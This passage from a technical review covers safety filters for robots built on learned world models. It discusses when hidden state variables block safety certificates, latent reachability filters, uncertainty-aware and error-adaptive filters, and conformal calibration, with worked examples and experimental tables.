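Three properties of x₂ together cause the failure: it never affects the latent, it grows, and safety keeps falling as it grows. If any one of them is missing, some guarantee may be possible.

If c is not zero, x₂ affects how the latent z changes, and an observer can calculate x₂ as (dz/dt − u)/c. This calculation amplifies measurement errors when c is close to zero. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.02 in the measured dz/dt becomes an error of 2 in x₂. Mootz and colleagues do not establish how much time and sensor accuracy an observer needs as c approaches zero.

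If a is positive, x₂ stays within a limited range and the filter can keep a margin for it.

If the effect of x₂ on safety levels off, the filter can assume that the effect is at its upper limit. For example, if ℓ tanh(x₂) replaces ℓx₂ in the formula for h, that term never exceeds ℓ. Then φ = 1 − z − ℓ is a certificate, even though x₂ is still hidden and still grows. With ℓ = 0.5, the filter only has to keep z at or below 0.5.

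Sometimes a controller can also keep a hidden variable safe without measuring it. Suppose the temperature sensor of the battery cell with cooling breaks. If the last reading was at most 10 °C, full cooling keeps the cell at or below 10 °C. This works only if the filter requires full cooling at every step and excessive cold does no harm. If the cell also had a lower temperature limit, no controller could guarantee both limits, because the gap between two possible temperatures grows by 10% per step regardless of the cooling. Two cells that start at 5 °C and 10 °C and receive the same cooling are 54 °C apart after 25 steps.

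When the hidden state is only partly hidden, the loss is gradual. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another. They prove that every rule for approving actions satisfies

p_unsafe + p_reject + δ ≥ 1

Here p_unsafe is an upper bound on the chance that the rule approves the action in the second state, where it is unsafe, and p_reject is an upper bound on the chance that the rule rejects the same action in the first state, where it is safe. The number δ measures how well the available information distinguishes the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

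Suppose the robot is in one of two identical rooms, and the left door leads to the stairs in one and to the charger in the other. Without a room sign, δ = 0, so a filter that lets the robot through the left door at most 1% of the time when the door leads to the stairs must block it at least 99% of the time when the door leads to the charger. If a blurred sign raises δ to 0.6, the filter may still have to block the robot from the charger 39% of the time. Making the filter's decision random does not help, because the inequality covers random rules too. Wan and colleagues list the ways around this limit: show in advance that the dangerous state cannot occur, choose an action that is safe in both states, or switch to a separate fallback.

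### How much safety can vary within a fiber

For systems where a guarantee is possible, Mootz and colleagues calculate its cost. They pick a reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect as the furthest that true safety can fall below its value there:

D(z) = largest value of h(x_z) − h(x) over all reachable states x with latent z

If every state on a fiber is equally safe, its defect is zero, however different the states are in other ways. Let D be the largest defect on any reachable fiber. The main theorem then states that

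h(x(t)) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

at all times t. The left-hand side is the true safety of the real system. Lγ/α is the margin for model error that Lutkus and colleagues derived, with L the steepest slope of the barrier, γ the error of the latent model and α the rate at which the barrier may shrink. D covers everything that the encoder cannot distinguish.

The theorem assumes that φ satisfies the barrier condition on the latent model, that D is finite, and that φ(z) never exceeds the true safety h(x_z) of the reference state. It also assumes that the system starts where φ is at least −Lγ/α. The proof combines the fact that φ never falls below −Lγ/α with the fact that h is never more than D below φ.

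The theorem does not yet guarantee safety, because its bound is negative and safety requires h ≥ 0. For example, h could be 1 − |p|/2 for a cart at position p on a track that extends 2 m to either side of its centre. If L = 0.5, γ = 0.8, α = 4 and D = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that h ≥ −0.15, which allows the cart to be up to 30 cm past the end of the track.

To guarantee safety, the filter has to enforce a shifted barrier, φ − (Lγ/α + D), which is φ − 0.15 in the example. Model error can still let this shifted function fall to −0.1, so φ stays at or above 0.05. The true safety value h is at most 0.05 lower than φ, so h ≥ 0 and the cart stays on the track. The designer has to check again that the controller can satisfy the barrier condition for the shifted function. The shift also reduces how much of the track the cart can use. Since h is at most 1, a total margin above 1 would leave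 no allowed positions.

The two-variable system shows how D depends on the hidden dynamics. Mootz and colleagues hold x₁ at 0.5, start x₂ between −0.5 and 0.8, and set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. With x₂ = 0 as the reference state, their formula gives these values:

| Decay rate a of the hidden variable | Upper limit of x₂ | Barrier φ | Fiber defect D | Worst true safety h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
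| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | None | 0.5 | Infinite | No lower limit |

The barrier has the same value in every row. So a hidden variable that decays can still make the system unsafe if it decays slowly and something keeps driving it. Detectability makes the defect finite, but the defect may still be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

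### When safety does not depend on the whole state

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues find exactly when a hidden state rules out a continuous certificate. A direction in the state space is hidden if moving the state along it never changes the latent, now or later. Over time, a displacement along a hidden direction may die out or grow. When h is a linear function of the state plus a constant, they call it safety-detectable if it does not depend on any hidden direction along which displacements grow. If h is safety-detectable, D is finite and the theorem above applies. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists.

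The proof of the negative half extends the earlier example. We can make two copies of any trajectory by shifting its starting state slightly, forwards for one and backwards for the other, along a growing hidden direction that affects h. All three trajectories have the same latent, so they receive the same inputs. The gap between them grows, and because h is linear, the shift raises h in one copy by as much as it lowers h in the other. A certificate would have to stay below the lower of these two values of h, which falls without limit.

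This result assumes that the starting states and the visible part of the state stay within finite limits, and that no hidden direction lies exactly between growth and decay. The negative half also assumes that there is a range of starting states around at least one trajectory whose safety does not improve without limit. This condition excludes controllers like the one that cools the battery cell forever.

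Four combinations of hidden variables and limits from the earlier examples illustrate the rule. The battery has no cooling here, and the filter measures neither temperature:

| Hidden variable | What the safety limit concerns | Is a certificate possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Brake disc heat, which dies out | Distance to the wall | Yes |
| Brake disc heat, which dies out | Disc temperature | Yes, with a margin |
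| Battery cell heat, which grows | Distance to the wall | Yes |
| Battery cell heat, which grows | Cell temperature | No |

The third row shows that safety can be certifiable even if the whole state is not detectable. No observer can track the cell's temperature from position readings, but a filter that only has to keep the car off the wall doesn't need to estimate it. An engineer can check the condition from the system's matrices and the safety function before training a policy or a barrier.

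The same idea appeared earlier in estimation theory. In *Nonlinear Functional Estimation*, Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023) ask when an observer can estimate a chosen function of the state rather than the whole state. For linear systems, this requires every mode to be stable, visible in the measurements or irrelevant to the function. They extend this to nonlinear systems by requiring the detectability function W to grow only with the difference in the quantity of interest, not with the distance between two states. They prove that this weaker property is necessary and sufficient for a stable estimator, and use it to estimate the total load in a power system whose full state is not detectable. For safety in nonlinear systems, Mootz and colleagues prove that the defect is finite if the dropped variables contract, but not that it must be infinite otherwise.

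### Testing encoders on a cart and pole

Mootz and colleagues then simulate a cart that balances a pole while moving along the track described above. The state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on the force on the cart but not on the cart's position. An encoder that keeps only the two pole variables therefore allows an exact latent model, but it drops the cart's position, which determines safety.

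Two runs with this encoder started with the pole leaning by 0.1 radians. In the first, the cart began at rest in the centre. In the second, it began 1.5 m from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent and the inputs were the same in both runs throughout. The carts left the track at opposite ends, the first after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds.

The next experiment used neural encoders that compress the four state variables into two numbers, called the latent. One variant learned to make the latent predictable and to imitate a controller with access to the full state. The other had an additional loss that kept the cart's position readable from the latent. Each variant had 30 encoders, trained with matched random seeds on 40 recorded runs of eight seconds each.

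To test whether the theorem could say anything useful, they compared the highest value of each barrier with the estimated total margin Lγ/α + D. If the margin was larger, the bound could not certify a single position on the track. These are the results for α = 4:

| | Without the position loss | With the position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the position read from the latent | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
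| Average latent model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The count excludes one encoder without the position loss because its cart left the track. With the position loss, the median defect fell from the equivalent of 1.6 m of track to about 6 cm, and the ranges of the two variants did not overlap. The two variants imitated the controller equally well, so keeping the position readable did not make the policy worse.

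The count of 29 out of 30 depends partly on α, because a larger α shrinks the margin for model error. Of the encoders with the position loss, 3 had a usable bound at α = 1, 19 at α = 2, and all 30 at α = 8. No encoder without the position loss had a usable bound at any of these settings.

A usable bound is also not the same as safe behavior. The cart stayed on the track with all 59 encoders in the comparison, including the 30 without a usable bound. In the excluded case, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

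The results also do not certify any of the encoders, because the researchers estimated γ and D from samples and the true values could be larger. They did not build a filter for the shifted barrier, and they tested only small systems. Training required true states, their rates of change and a controller with full information, none of which a robot with a camera usually has. The theory covers only encoders without memory, but many world models, the learned models that predict the consequences of actions, carry information from one step to the next.

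The fiber defect is less informative when engineers have only records labelled safe or unsafe. It equals 1 if even one fiber contains both labels, so it cannot rank encoders. Mootz, Amani and Akhavan instead count how often safe and unsafe cases overlap.

### Why a low forecast error can mislead

Encoders with and without a usable bound had overlapping ranges of model error γ, and the average was slightly higher for those with one, so γ did not identify the good encoders. An encoder can make forecasting easier by dropping whatever is hard to predict, including variables that matter for safety.

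*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a common type of world model can discard information needed for control even when its training loss is at its minimum. This type of model learns by predicting its own next latent, and an additional loss keeps the latents spread out so that the encoder cannot map everything to the same point. The paper constructs linear systems in which an encoder keeps only the variables that die out by themselves. Those variables evolve independently of the rest, so the model can predict them perfectly, and the latents are well spread. This minimises the training loss, but no controller that uses only this latent can stabilise the system.

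Their remedy is to train the encoder so that a second network can infer the robot's actions from the latents before and after them. If the second network can recover the actions exactly, and the training actions were varied enough, a linear encoder cannot have dropped any direction of the state that the actions can reach in the time between those latents. On a simulated cart and pole with camera images, a linear controller based on the latent succeeded in none of ten trials without this training objective and in all ten with it. However, planners that repeatedly searched for good action sequences succeeded in at least 90% of trials even without it. The original encoder must therefore have kept much of the necessary information in a form that the linear controller could not use.

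This remedy is not enough for safety because it preserves only information about what the robot's actions can influence. A fault like the one in the uncooled battery cell grows whatever the robot does. Since the actions don't affect the cell's temperature, an encoder can reconstruct every action perfectly and still discard the temperature.

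## What happens when filters use learned world models that miss part of the state?

Filters built on learned world models can prevent failures that are hard to write down as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. They are much less reliable when safety depends on something the sensors do not show. In one experiment, a robot had to keep a pan of wax from overheating. A filter with an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while a filter that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time.

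### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter. It has four learned parts:

- The encoder turns camera images and the robot's own joint readings into a latent z.
- The latent dynamics model predicts the next latent z′ from the current latent and an action.
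- The failure classifier ℓ(z) is negative if the latent corresponds to a failure. The researchers train it on images that people have labelled as safe or unsafe.
- The safety value function V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

The value function is the solution of the safety Bellman equation:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′) over all actions a}

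For the stopping car, if ℓ is the distance s to the wall, V is the safety margin s − v²/10. When the car is 9 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, ℓ is 9 but V is −1, because the car needs 10 m to stop. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible terminal set, so the filter only has to look one step ahead. It accepts a proposed action if V(z′) exceeds a small threshold ε. Otherwise, it switches to a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest V.

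A latent can contain hundreds of numbers or more, so nobody can solve this equation exactly. Nakamura and colleagues train a neural network to approximate V by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot causes no further spills at this stage.

If the world model predicts several possible outcomes, the equation uses the average of V over them. Suppose a hidden variable makes V equal to 1 in half of cases and −0.5 in the other half. The average is 0.25, so a filter with a threshold of 0.2 would allow an action that leads to failure half the time. According to the paper, designers could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead.

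The researchers could compare the filter with the exact solution for a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. They chose 250 starting states from which the exact controller stays safe. The fallback policy kept the car safe in 240 of these cases, and a policy that received the true state during training and testing did so in 246. Nothing important was hidden in this test, because the image showed the car's position, a sensor gave its heading, and its speed was constant.

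In the main experiment, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random motions, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. They put the filter around a policy that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag to lift the bag by its closed end. On its own, the policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs and often spilled most of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost a single Skittle. A better policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

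The cameras could not show where the Skittles were inside the bag, but the bag's position and recent motion evidently gave the filter enough information to prevent spills. The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from the stiffer bags of classic and peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the dynamics model predicted their motion wrongly. Stiffness had hardly varied during training, so training did not require the model to represent it.

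The researchers acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. The classifier also covers only failures that people can recognise in an image. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets users change the safety limit while the robot is running by supplying a picture of what it should avoid, but an ordinary photograph still cannot specify a temperature limit.

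### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim and colleagues tested latent filters on two tasks in which an ordinary camera misses something important. In the first, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72 °C. The camera shows when the wax has melted but not how hot it is. The researchers call this an estimation gap, because the observations do not determine whether the system is currently breaking the limit.

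The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The camera-only filter intervened at about 69 °C on average, but its fallback policy then left the pan where it was in 17 of 20 trials. In one recording of a safe lift, the camera-only world model wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat anyway. Training on such predictions does little to teach a fallback policy to lift the pan.

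In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle had to leave a hot zone before it overheated, but the camera images showed the damage only after the vehicle had left. The camera-only filter stopped the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated with no visible sign. A filter that also used infrared images drove the vehicle out in time.

In the second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera shows a spill once it has happened, but not whether the bottle contains rice. This is a prediction gap, because a failure can be observed but not reliably predicted from the observations.

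The researchers switched the filter off and let the robot tilt a full bottle 50 times. They recorded the predicted probability of a spill for each action sequence that caused one. The camera-only model put this probability below 20% for more than half of the sequences. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper did so for only one.

The camera-only model's low risk estimates reflect overconfidence as well as missing information. The bottle was empty in half of the training recordings, so a model that could not tell whether the bottle was empty might reasonably have put the risk of a steep tilt near 50%.

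### Testing for the gaps in advance

To find estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reduces the uncertainty about the safety label Y. They train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and calculate

I(Y; X) / H(Y) ≥ 1 − H(P, Q) / H(Y)

Here I(Y; X) is the mutual information between the observation and the label, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without any observation, and H(P, Q) is the classifier's average prediction loss. The right-hand side is 1 if the classifier always predicts the label with certainty and 0 if the observation does not help it at all. These were the results:

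| Observations | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: classifier accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.221 | 87.0% | 0.962 |
| Infrared (wax) or touch (rice) | 0.801 | 96.9% | 0.221 |
| Both | 0.853 | 97.9% | 0.968 |

Accuracy greatly overstates how well the camera works for the wax task. Most of the wax images are safe, so a classifier can score well by labeling nearly all of them "safe".

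A low score may mean that the image lacks the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that the simple classifier failed to extract it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, note that two histories can be equivalent for predicting a reward and still differ in a variable that determines which actions are safe. An encoder that works well for the task can therefore discard information the filter needs.

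In a maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, the images showed a block that a rolling ball had to avoid, but the world model's latent did not retain it. A filter that used this latent rejected 30% of safe actions. Adding safety labels to the world model's training did not help, but a filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, rejected 16%. All three filters accepted about 2% of unsafe actions. A separate encoder would not solve the wax problem, because the camera images do not contain the temperature.

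The rice task passes the mutual-information test because the camera images show spills that have already happened. Kim and colleagues therefore use a second test for prediction gaps. They give the world model three steps of history, have it predict 16 steps without new observations and check whether it classifies the outcome correctly.

In the wax task, the camera-only model classified 83% of outcomes correctly, compared with 98% for the model with infrared. Nearly all the difference came from false alarms. In the rice task, both models scored about 98%, and the gap became clear only in cases where they disagreed, of which the camera-only model got 25% right and the model with touch 75%. An engineer with only a camera could not have made this comparison and might have concluded that nothing was missing.

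### What the remedies cost

For the wax task, Kim and colleagues used the infrared camera during training but not afterwards. The new world model received only ordinary images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The temperatures in this table follow from the infrared brightness that the paper reports:

| What the filter receives | What its world model learned to reconstruct | Trials in which it lifted the pan | Temperature when it intervened (mean ± standard deviation) |
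|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera images | 3 of 20 | 69 ± 6 °C |
| Camera and infrared | Both | 20 of 20 | 71 ± 1.5 °C |
| Camera | Both | 20 of 20 | 67 ± 4 °C |

The extra training taught the fallback policy which action to take, but not when to take it. The mutual-information score stayed low, at 0.15, because the camera images contained no more information than before. The filter still intervened at widely varying temperatures, usually earlier than necessary. This remedy works only if actions affect temperature the same way after training. Lifting a pan off a hotplate always helps, so the policy can choose the right action without an accurate temperature estimate. If the right action changed with the temperature, better training alone would not be enough.

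For the rice task, the researchers left the world model unchanged and made the filter more cautious. They used conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through about 12% of spill-causing action sequences. The camera-only filter then had to reject every sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more. With the touch sensor, the threshold was 24%.

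In 50 new trials with a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill 14% of the time, close to the target. In 50 trials with an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours, but the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

The camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike. By the inequality of Wan and colleagues, the two error rates of a filter that cannot distinguish the cases add up to at least 100%. The camera-only filter's rates add up to 96%, which is within sampling error of 100% for 50 trials, while those of the filter with touch add up to 54%. Calibration can lower one error rate at the expense of the other, but only better information can lower both.

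### Treating uncertainty as a failure

World models can also be wrong about situations that were missing from their training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training data had no recordings of a car entering a forbidden zone. When the researchers simulated a car entering the zone, the world model predicted that it would suddenly jump to a safe place.

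Their filter, UNISafe, uses an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks that learn the same task separately. Each network predicts a probability distribution for the next latent. The networks tend to agree on familiar combinations of latent and action and to disagree on unfamiliar ones. The filter measures their disagreement as

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

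where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. UNISafe then replaces the failure function ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, with κ > 0

The new function is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. The researchers calibrate ε on held-out recordings so that few familiar transitions count as failures. They then compute the safety value from this function, so the fallback policy learns to steer away from unfamiliar situations before reaching them.

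In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty measure | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Same design, using predicted noise instead of u | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

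UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary latent filter, but it intervened about five times as often. It also prevented more collapses than the ordinary latent filter when a real robot playing Jenga replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse.

UNISafe cannot detect a variable that was missing from the observations throughout training, because u measures disagreement between the networks and removes any uncertainty they share. For example, if half of the recorded bottles were full, every network might learn that a tilt causes a spill half the time. The average prediction and each individual prediction would then have an entropy of 1 bit, so u would be zero. If half of the networks instead predicted a spill with certainty and the other half predicted no spill with certainty, u would be 1 bit.

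Seo and colleagues deliberately remove this shared uncertainty because it can make the filter too cautious. They attribute part of it to partial observability. The last row of the table shows a version that uses this uncertainty as the warning sign. That version might be more cautious with the rice bottle, but it would be just as cautious with an empty bottle as with a full one.

Disagreement between networks can also be misleading in long forecasts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks for a widely used type of latent world model and compared its 50-step forecasts with simulations of the same actions. When a forecast began in an unfamiliar state, the networks disagreed strongly at first, but their disagreement soon fell to a normal level while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The forecasts had drifted back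 to familiar parts of the latent space, where the networks agreed, and no longer matched what the simulated robot was doing. UNISafe checks every predicted step, so it can still catch the first unfamiliar one, but low disagreement later in a forecast is not evidence that the forecast is right.

### Correcting the safety value from observed errors

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, instead measure how wrong the world model has recently been. After each action, their filter compares the latent ẑ that the model predicted with the latent z that the encoder computes from the new observation:

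e(t) = ‖z(t) − ẑ(t)‖

The recent errors determine a radius q, up to a fixed maximum. The filter then replaces the safety value of the next predicted latent with the lowest value within that radius:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

When the forecasts have been accurate, q is small and the filter behaves almost like an ordinary latent filter, but poor forecasts increase q and make the filter intervene earlier. The filter starts with the maximum radius because it has not yet observed any errors. The method resembles constraint tightening, except that the margin comes from past errors rather than a proven bound on the next error.

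The first test used a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The forecast error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the filter steered it around an obstacle. With UNISafe, the car crashed because the networks had all been trained on the same data, which included no slippery zone, and all made the same wrong forecast.

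Another method, from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), also failed to avoid the obstacle. As the system runs, this method adjusts the threshold for switching to the fallback. In Cao and Bansal's test, its adjustments depended on whether the safety value function was consistent with its training target. The value function and the target both came from the same incorrect world model, so they stayed consistent for several steps after the car had sped up.

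Cao and Bansal then made 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They replayed recorded actions, some from throws that had missed the bin, and counted how many misses each filter prevented. Under familiar conditions, all the filters prevented a significant number. When the robot jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new method still prevented many misses, but the other two prevented few. When the researchers delayed the observations by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters prevented half as many misses as the new method.

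In a simulated task where a robot had to move a globe past a vase, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when the timing was changed or the observations were delayed. However, it often stalled because it classified so many situations as unfamiliar. The new method completed more runs but failed somewhat more often.

The method's theorem limits how often the forecast error exceeds the radius, not how often the robot fails. With the settings for the tomato task, the limit is 45% of steps plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with a probability of 75%. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter changes the robot's actions. Cao and Bansal state that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee.

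The method can detect an unobserved variable only once that variable affects later observations. The slippery floor changed the car's position in the next image, so the error appeared while there was still time to steer. In the camera images, a full rice bottle looks the same as an empty one until the first grains fall, so a forecast of no spill looks correct until then. The temperature of the wax doesn't affect the images until the wax melts, and by then it may be too hot. Mootz and colleagues proved that if a hidden variable never affects the latent, no measure of forecast error can reveal it.

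## Can calibration on recorded failures replace a bound on forecast error?

Calibration on recorded failures can replace a bound on forecast error only if the engineer accepts a weaker guarantee. A bound covers every state in the operating region, including unrecorded ones. Calibration limits the average chance that a filter misses a failure, and only for failures that resemble the recorded ones. But calibration needs no equations of motion and works with any learned filter, even one with an inaccurate world model.

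### Setting a threshold from recorded failures

A learned filter gives each proposed action a score, such as the predicted probability of a spill, and refuses the action if the score reaches a threshold τ. To choose τ, the engineer collects n hazards, which are actions after which the fallback could no longer prevent a failure. Nobody may have used these hazards to train the filter. If δ is the acceptable chance of missing a hazard, the rule of conformal calibration is

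k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, and τ = the k-th smallest of the n scores

Suppose the engineer has 49 recorded hazards and wants a miss level of 2%. Then k = 1, so τ is the lowest recorded score, say 0.07. The filter misses the next hazard only if that hazard scores below 0.07, making its score the lowest of all 50. If each of the 50 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, the chance of a miss is 1/50, or 2%. With 48 recorded hazards, the chance would be 1/49, which is slightly too high, and the filter could reach 2% only by refusing everything. In general, a miss level of δ requires the number of recorded hazards, n, to be at least 1/δ − 1.

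The proof depends on the "equally likely" assumption, formally called exchangeability. It means that reordering the recorded hazards and the new one would not change their joint probability distribution. This holds for independent draws from the same distribution, but not when the recorded hazards come from dry roads and the new one occurs on ice.

The proof holds even if the scores are uninformative. A filter that assigned scores at random would also miss only 2% of hazards, but it would reject about 98% of safe actions. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to warning systems for driving and robotic grasping. With good scores, fewer than 1% of safe situations triggered an alarm in many of their tests.

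### What a 2% miss level means

The 2% is an average over all the sets of hazards that the engineer might have recorded, so the miss rate for a particular set can be higher. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) notes that, for one fixed calibration set, the probability of a correct result follows a Beta distribution. With 49 hazards and no tied scores, the true miss rate is above 2% for 37% of possible sets and above 5% for 8% of them. An engineer who uses the lowest score as the threshold and wants to be 95% sure of a miss rate of at most 2% needs 149 hazards.

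The guarantee also applies to one hazardous proposal at a time. If a policy makes ten such proposals and the misses are independent, the filter has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of missing at least one. In practice, misses may cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that clustering matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one imminent collision, but more to a company with a large fleet, where many cars could fail at once. In two sets of real driving data, they found no strong correlation between misses.

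Finally, rejecting a hazardous action helps only if the fallback works. Mootz and colleagues prove that a calibrated filter leaves the recoverable set in one step with probability at most δ. They label each recorded action by simulating the fallback after it, so recorded outcomes replace the forecast, but their proof still requires a fallback that reaches a terminal set and stays there.

### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

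Calibration fixes how often a filter misses hazards, so an uninformative latent makes the filter refuse safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measure this effect from labelled records. Because two recorded latents are almost never exactly equal, the researchers group similar latents and similar actions into cells instead of using fibers. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

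Take three cells with these records:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain 60 of the 150 safe actions, so the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard has to refuse both cells, including their 40% of the safe actions. It can accept cell A, which contains no hazards. The paper proves that, for any number of cells, the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can refuse equals the overlap.

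A single hazard can have a large effect. If the filter were allowed to accept one hazard in ten, it could accept cell B and would refuse only 20 of the 150 safe actions, or 13%. The overlap also depends on cell size. It would be zero if every recorded action had its own cell, so it is useful only for comparing latents at the same resolution.

### The maze experiment

Mootz and colleagues compared three latents in the maze experiment mentioned earlier. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal through a simulated U-shaped maze that contains a block in a different place each episode. The camera images show the block, but the ball's position and speed carry no information about it. Each action is five pushes. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead.

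The planner's latent came from a world model that learned without safety labels. The jointly trained latent came from the same kind of model with an additional loss for predicting the labels. The third latent came from a separate encoder that learned only from safety labels. The researchers trained the same small classifier on each latent and calibrated it at 2%. They used one hazard from each of 598 episodes, which made the 11th smallest score the threshold:

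| Latent | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Each filter accepted about 2% of all hazards, as the theorem predicts, but the filter on the planner's latent accepted 15% of the hazards that only the block caused. Its overall rate was 1.8%, so block hazards can have made up at most about an eighth of the total. The overall rate stayed low because the filter rejected nearly all the other hazards, which were mostly collisions with walls.

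A second test confirmed that the planner's latent did not represent the block. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the safety encoder was correct in both scenes for 86% of the pairs.

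An engineer who knows about the block can calibrate on block hazards alone. Luo and colleagues describe this variant, which divides the cases into categories and gives a guarantee for each. At 2%, it requires at least 49 recorded hazards in every category. This calibration would not help the filter detect the block, so the filter would have to reject more safe actions, as the camera-only filter did with the rice bottle. The engineer also cannot create a category for a hidden cause they have not thought of.

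The refusal rate depends on how easily the classifier can use the information it receives, as well as on how much information is missing. Given the full state of the simulator, the same small classifier refused 26% of safe actions, more than it did with the safety encoder's latent. The full state contains everything relevant, but the safety encoder had put the information in a form that the classifier could use more easily. A trained classifier can also separate cases within a cell, which is why the filter on the planner's latent refused only 30% of safe actions despite an overlap of about 96%.

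At stricter miss levels, the filters refused more safe actions. At a miss level of 0.2%, the filter with the safety encoder refused 28% of safe actions and the one on the planner's latent refused 67%. At 20%, all three filters refused about 4%.

### From random actions to a planner

The recorded actions were random. Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter for 150 episodes of up to 60 actions. An episode ended early if the ball reached the goal or touched something. The first two columns below cover the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal, and the last two cover all 150:

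| Filter | Reached goal | Stopped short | Hit a wall | Hit the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Full state, for reference | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter and had far fewer collisions. The other two filters prevented more collisions, but largely by stopping the ball.

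About 7% of episodes with the safety encoder still ended in a collision. This is consistent with the 2% level, because an episode can contain many hazardous proposals. But the theorem does not cover these episodes, because a planner chooses different actions from a random policy. The researchers leave a guarantee for the planner's actions to future work.

### Calibrating the model's error instead

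An engineer can also calibrate the forecasts themselves, using forecast errors from held-out recordings as the scores, and plan with the resulting margins. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the next error is at most the p-th smallest of K recorded errors with probability at least 1 − δ, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ) rounded up. With 99 errors and δ = 1%, the bound is the largest recorded error.

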